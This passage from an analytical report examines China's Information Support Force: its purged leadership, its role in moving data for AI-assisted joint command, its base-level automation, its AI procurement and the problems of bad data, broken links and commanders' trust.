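The CMC's leadership seems to be recovering more slowly. In September, Intelligence Online's *La liste secrète des 20 postes à pourvoir au sommet d'un commandement* (2026) reported that an internal document listed 20 of the commission's 26 leading posts as vacant. This is one outlet's account of one document, but it is consistent with the general picture. If it is right, the theaters may have commanders in place to request ISF units before the CMC has a full staff to allocate them.

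Military exercises give some idea of the practical effect. In 2024, the PLA started large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that prompted them. In 2025, it took 19 days to start the April exercise and 12 to start the December one. The Eastern Theater had no commander for about nine months of that year, and Bonny Lin of CSIS thinks the April exercise looked hastily organized, although she allows that the delays may have had political causes. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and none of the six was a complex, multi-service exercise. Lin and colleagues suspect that the losses in the Joint Staff Department, which helps plan such exercises, were partly responsible.

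They also found that daily operations continued largely as before under acting commanders. This evidence doesn't measure the ISF directly, but it suggests that the force can keep the networks running without a full CMC, and that resolving a dispute over its scarce units in a fast-moving crisis would be much harder.

### Who leads the ISF now

Li Wei, the ISF's commissar, was reported missing from mid-2025. Lin and colleagues listed him as likely purged on 24 February 2026, and he lost his seat in China's legislature two days later. The communique of the Central Committee's October meeting names him among 16 military officers whose cases the meeting reviewed. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that the meeting ratified the Politburo's earlier decision to expel all 16. With Li's removal, the force lost its only known leader with theater grade.

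Bi Yi was still the commander in February 2026, according to Lin and colleagues. His absence from the communique's list of 16 officers is some evidence that he still commands the force, but not proof, because CSIS has found that many officers disappeared months before any announcement. No later public appearance by Bi is confirmed, nor is any replacement.

Bi could also leave through promotion. Taylor Fravel, a specialist on the Chinese military at MIT, writes in the CSIS collection that only officers of deputy theater grade can fill the vacancies one level up. The purges have cut the number of these officers by more than a third, and an officer normally needs three to five years in grade before promotion. Bi has probably held that grade since at least July 2023, when he became a deputy commander of the SSF, so he may already qualify.

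## The force's expected role in AI-enabled joint operations

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as a move from mechanization (better machinery) through informatization (networks and data) to intelligentization (AI and related technologies). The PLA is now working on the last two together, according to Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). It wants to gather very large amounts of data and analyse it with AI so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. PLA writers call this way of fighting "intelligentized warfare". The term gained official standing in China's 2019 defence white paper, as Maud Descamps notes in *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* (2026), a commentary for the Stockholm research institute ISDP.

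The ISF's expected role in intelligentized warfare is mostly to make sure that data from different sources reaches software in time and in a form it can use. For example, a Navy drone, an Air Force radar and a satellite might each detect a ship east of Taiwan. Software could work out that all three reports concern the same ship, identify it and suggest which missile unit should fire, but only if the reports arrive in time, use the same coordinates and clock, and describe the ship in terms that the software can match.

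### Why AI-assisted command would depend on the ISF

Joint decisions need data from many units, and AI tools need that data in common formats and without long delays. The ISF runs the networks that carry the data and sets standards for it, so AI-assisted command will depend on the ISF. No known official text makes this whole argument, but official sources support most of its steps.

| Step | Main support | Status |
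| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint decisions need data from many units | PLA doctrine and Xi's instructions to the force | Official |
| AI tools need data in common formats, delivered quickly | PLA Daily on data standards and slow data products | Official for data in general, inference for AI |
| The ISF runs the shared networks | Xi's 2024 speeches and several unit reports | Official |
| The ISF sets data standards | Liu and colleagues on one base's cloud platform | Partial |
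| AI-assisted command will depend on the ISF | Wuthnow and Descamps | Analysts' inference |

The step about standards is the weakest of the factual steps. Wuthnow notes that in 2018 PLA Daily wrote of "conceptual, organizational, and technical obstacles" in the PLA's network information systems and called for unified data standards. The ISF base that Liu and colleagues visited in 2026 is doing some of this work by building a cloud platform for the whole PLA, with one data standard and one type of terminal interface. But the base may not have the power to impose that standard on the services' equipment, such as a Navy radar or a Rocket Force launcher. No known rule gives the ISF the final say over the format of the data that this equipment produces.

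### What analysts expect

Wuthnow has become more cautious about the ISF's role in AI. In June 2024, he wrote that the force would be "tasked with" upgrading command systems to make better use of AI. By April 2025, he considered it only "logical to assume" that this was one purpose of its work. He also thought that the ISF's higher grade would help it lobby for money and authority, and push for more AI in data processing and decision-making. The 2025 wording is better because he quotes no order from Xi or the CMC giving the force the task of upgrading command systems for AI. He does cite a Chinese article claiming that network information systems can help commanders by analysing data, predicting trends and evaluating combat plans, functions that go well beyond communications.

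The senior colonel predicts that commanders will spend 15 percent of their time on information and 85 percent on operations, reversing the supposed split in past wars. Wuthnow does not name the officer, and the passage he quotes does not identify the wars, the commanders or any method of measurement. No study behind the figures is known, and the exact reversal looks more like rhetoric than a forecast. The colonel also credits the improvement to network integration, not to AI.

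A better network can add to a commander's work, as it did when the unit in Pan and Dai's report sent its users all its data without selecting any of it. One of the unit's engineers compared raw data to cloth and said that users wanted finished clothes. To get close to the colonel's 15 percent, the PLA would need people or software to select and process the data for each user.

Dahm suggests that the ISF "could be" the PLA's answer to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the American effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. According to Wuthnow, Chinese analysts studied JADC2 and the Joint Information Environment, an American program announced in 2012 to bring communications, computing and other services onto one platform. But the PLA's goal is older than JADC2, which appeared in the late 2010s. A 2015 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* already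 called for joint combat capabilities based on network information systems. American progress may still have persuaded Chinese leaders to create a separate force for this work.

The ISF's work resembles the older American program more closely than it does JADC2. The ISF's shared cloud brings computing and data together in much the same way. JADC2 is also meant to help commanders match targets to weapons. ISF soldiers have transmitted firing orders over their networks in exercises, but there is no public evidence that the force helps choose the targets.

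Descamps argues that the creation of the ISF reflects a shift in how China sees data, from a by-product of military activity to a strategic resource. PLA Daily's editors also called data a new strategic resource in their introduction to Sun and Cheng's *Data Orders* (2026), the first article in a series, and wrote that future war would in a sense be a fight over data. The current work of ISF units is better evidence for this view than the force's founding, since the ISF took over an existing communications organization. *Data Orders* describes an ISF data team whose office telephone hardly rang ten years ago, when its main job was to update paper maps. In 2026, one engineer took more than ten calls in a morning. Callers wanted corrected load limits for bridges, the height of trees in a forest or the weakest part of a building that the Air Force planned to strike.

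Descamps is particularly concerned about civilian data from Europe, which could gain military value when somebody combines many harmless-looking datasets. The PLA Daily reports are not evidence for or against that concern, because the data they describe is mostly about terrain, weather, buildings and the PLA's own equipment.

### Automation at an ISF base

The June 2026 report by Liu and colleagues best shows how much the ISF still had to improve. During an exercise, a staff officer named Li noticed that the base needed several days, sometimes weeks, to collect information, process it and turn it into a data product. He proposed automated collection, online processing and "intelligent" production. An experienced colleague replied that the old method was slow but safe, and asked who would take the blame if the new one went wrong.

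The base's Party committee backed Li, and three of its units began trials. They built the terrain database and placed small data packages with front-line units in advance. Liu and colleagues report that updates, which took days or weeks under the old method, became much faster, but they do not say how long updates take now. They also do not name an AI model, so it is unclear what "intelligent" production meant in practice.

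The base's best-documented improvement was ordinary network engineering and did not need AI. An engineer sped up data loading on a warship by testing different ways of caching, which means keeping a copy of the data close to the user. Other units then adopted the technique and fixed nearly a hundred slow systems. Any later AI tool that needs the same data would also get it faster.

The cloud platform and the common database also prepare for AI more than they use it. The platform's equipment is spread over many places but works as one system. To win over the unit that feared its systems would be incompatible, a team from the base spent three months writing interface standards and adapter software. For the database, the base's staff installed software at other units and sorted and labelled data that had followed different standards. They had decided early on to collect everything that might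 be useful to the whole PLA, although collecting only what the next exercise required would have brought quicker results. A developer would want a large, labelled collection like this to train or test a model, but Liu and colleagues do not mention anybody using it that way.

The base also had to change how it measured its service. Its staff used to list requests and close each one once they had dealt with it, but follow-up calls brought complaints about slow handling and tedious paperwork. The base then introduced work orders, which stay open until the product meets the unit's real needs, arrives on time and gets good feedback.

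*Information Support Force Unit Develops a Cross-Domain Work-Order System* (Ma, Zhou and Jin, 2026) describes a broader version that was in use by October. It grew out of a joint exercise in which electromagnetic interference disabled an Air Force unit's command system. The unit asked the ISF for help, but the paperwork took so long that the technicians arrived after that part of the exercise had ended. Soldiers can now log in from a combat terminal, choose the type of fault, mark their position and set the urgency. The system assigns a team and issues an electronic pass to the training area. An officer at the unit says approval now takes minutes. Fewer orders now require a visit, because soldiers fix many common faults themselves or with remote guidance. The system handles repairs and technical support and does not advise commanders on how to fight. Its weakness in war is that a unit whose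 communications have failed needs another working link to place an order.

Pan and Dai's November 2026 report describes the nearest thing to machine advice. The ISF team that made sea-weather charts for a naval formation sailed with it and tested what data the ships needed in different waters. The formation's commander said that the resulting system also gives "action suggestions". Pan and Dai do not explain how the system works. It may use AI, but a fixed rule would be enough to tell a ship to avoid waves above its safe limit. In the Karakoram unit that Zhang and colleagues visited, an engineer decided to reroute a failed link, and software then carried out the change.

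People still do some analysis that is well suited to AI. In one exercise described by Sun and Cheng, soldiers studying battlefield data noticed that a patch of grass had changed shape several times within a few hours. They concluded that it was man-made, and the commander sent a team to attack the simulated enemy there. Software that compares images could watch many such patches at once.

### The search for AI models in ISF units

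No publicly known procurement notice or study links an AI model to a named ISF unit, but the PLA as a whole is trying to buy AI. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and reviewed a large share of them by hand. One request was for a system to match intelligence from several sources by target location, and another was for one to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne equipment at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

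Some of the requests resemble the ISF's own work, such as moving data between different networks, detecting intruders and displaying network traffic so that operators can spot anomalies. Few of these mentioned a specific AI technique, although most asked for the collection and analysis of large amounts of data. Probasco and colleagues leave out references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers cannot tell which units issued the requests. The ISF also existed for only about the last eight months of the period. It is also unclear from the requests whether the PLA received what it asked for. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

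Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They connected none of these documents to the ISF. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice from "a military unit in Anhui Province". The unit wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". The unit's force is not identified, and the offensive functions would fit the Cyberspace Force better than the ISF.

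The ISF's closest link to research on AI-enabled command is through a military college. In 2025, four researchers at the National University of Defense Technology's College of Information and Communication presented a paper on using DeepSeek to improve military command. Global Times (2025) reports that the PLA formed the ISF's engineering university from that college and a communications institute of the Army Engineering University. Some of those training the force's future officers have therefore probably studied language models as command tools.

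According to Cheung and Lau, the four researchers claimed that DeepSeek's design matches the accuracy of models in the class of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, but takes about 40 percent less energy to train. The paper also covered security measures, including watermarks to trace leaks and stricter login checks. It is a study of possible uses and does not show that any ISF unit runs DeepSeek.

The better-known Chinese experiments with AI in command came from institutions other than the ISF. Defense One (2025) describes "Aiwu LLM+", which uses language models to help plan tasks within command information systems. It comes from a laboratory at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, which is separate from the PLA's services and arms. In 2024, Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported on an "AI commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College.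 It had supreme command in computer war games and has been used only in the laboratory. If tools like these enter service, the ISF's networks may carry their data.

### Bad data, broken links and wary commanders

AI-assisted command would inherit the faults in the PLA's data. Liu and colleagues mention a simulated battle that stopped because nobody had live data on the condition of one type of equipment. In late November 2026, a unit was still asking the ISF for a single data format, so that information collected once could be used everywhere. An officer who knows the area may notice that a map is out of date, but software may base a confident recommendation on it. Also in November 2026, *Examining the Uncertainty of Intelligentized Command*, published in PLA Daily, argued that AI widens what commanders can see and speeds up calculation, but also hides uncertainty inside each link of the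 chain of command.

The network itself is a target. Wuthnow cites Chinese sources that doubt whether the PLA could maintain its communications in a high-intensity war. Sun and Cheng give an example from a joint exercise, in which a drone collected valuable data but had no working connection. Its operators had to wait until it landed, remove the memory card and load the data into a computer, and by then the chance to act had gone. The ISF team says that its drones can now send data in flight. If an enemy jammed the link, operators would again have to wait for the drone to land.

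One answer is to run the AI close to the user, on a drone or at a forward fire-control post, so that it keeps working when the connection fails. Cheung and Lau found considerable interest in this approach among PLA researchers. Running AI locally would also weaken the argument that AI-assisted command must depend on the ISF. A unit with its own model would still need maps, weather and target data from the network before the fighting began, and updates whenever the link returned, but it could operate for a while without them. The technology was not ready in 2025. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small unmanned platforms. They considered its V3 model more suitable, but found that it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

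Commanders also have to trust the system enough to share their data with it and act on its output. Reluctance to share data had already slowed the ISF base's cloud platform. Some commanders asked the team that Sun and Cheng visited what would happen if data were lost in transit. An engineer assured them that encryption protected the whole route, but encryption stops an enemy from reading the data and doesn't guarantee that it will arrive.

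Advice from AI raises a harder problem of trust. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. But an officer with poor judgement is less likely to notice when the software is wrong. Li's colleague asked who takes the blame if something goes wrong with automated data products. That question would be much more serious if the software had recommended opening fire.

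The ISF will need skilled people to build and check such tools, and Wuthnow doubts that it can compete with private companies for enough civilian software engineers and AI specialists. The unit in Ma, Zhou and Jin's report wrote its own work-order system, so the force has some programmers, but sending a repair team to the right place is a far easier task for software than advising a commander in battle.
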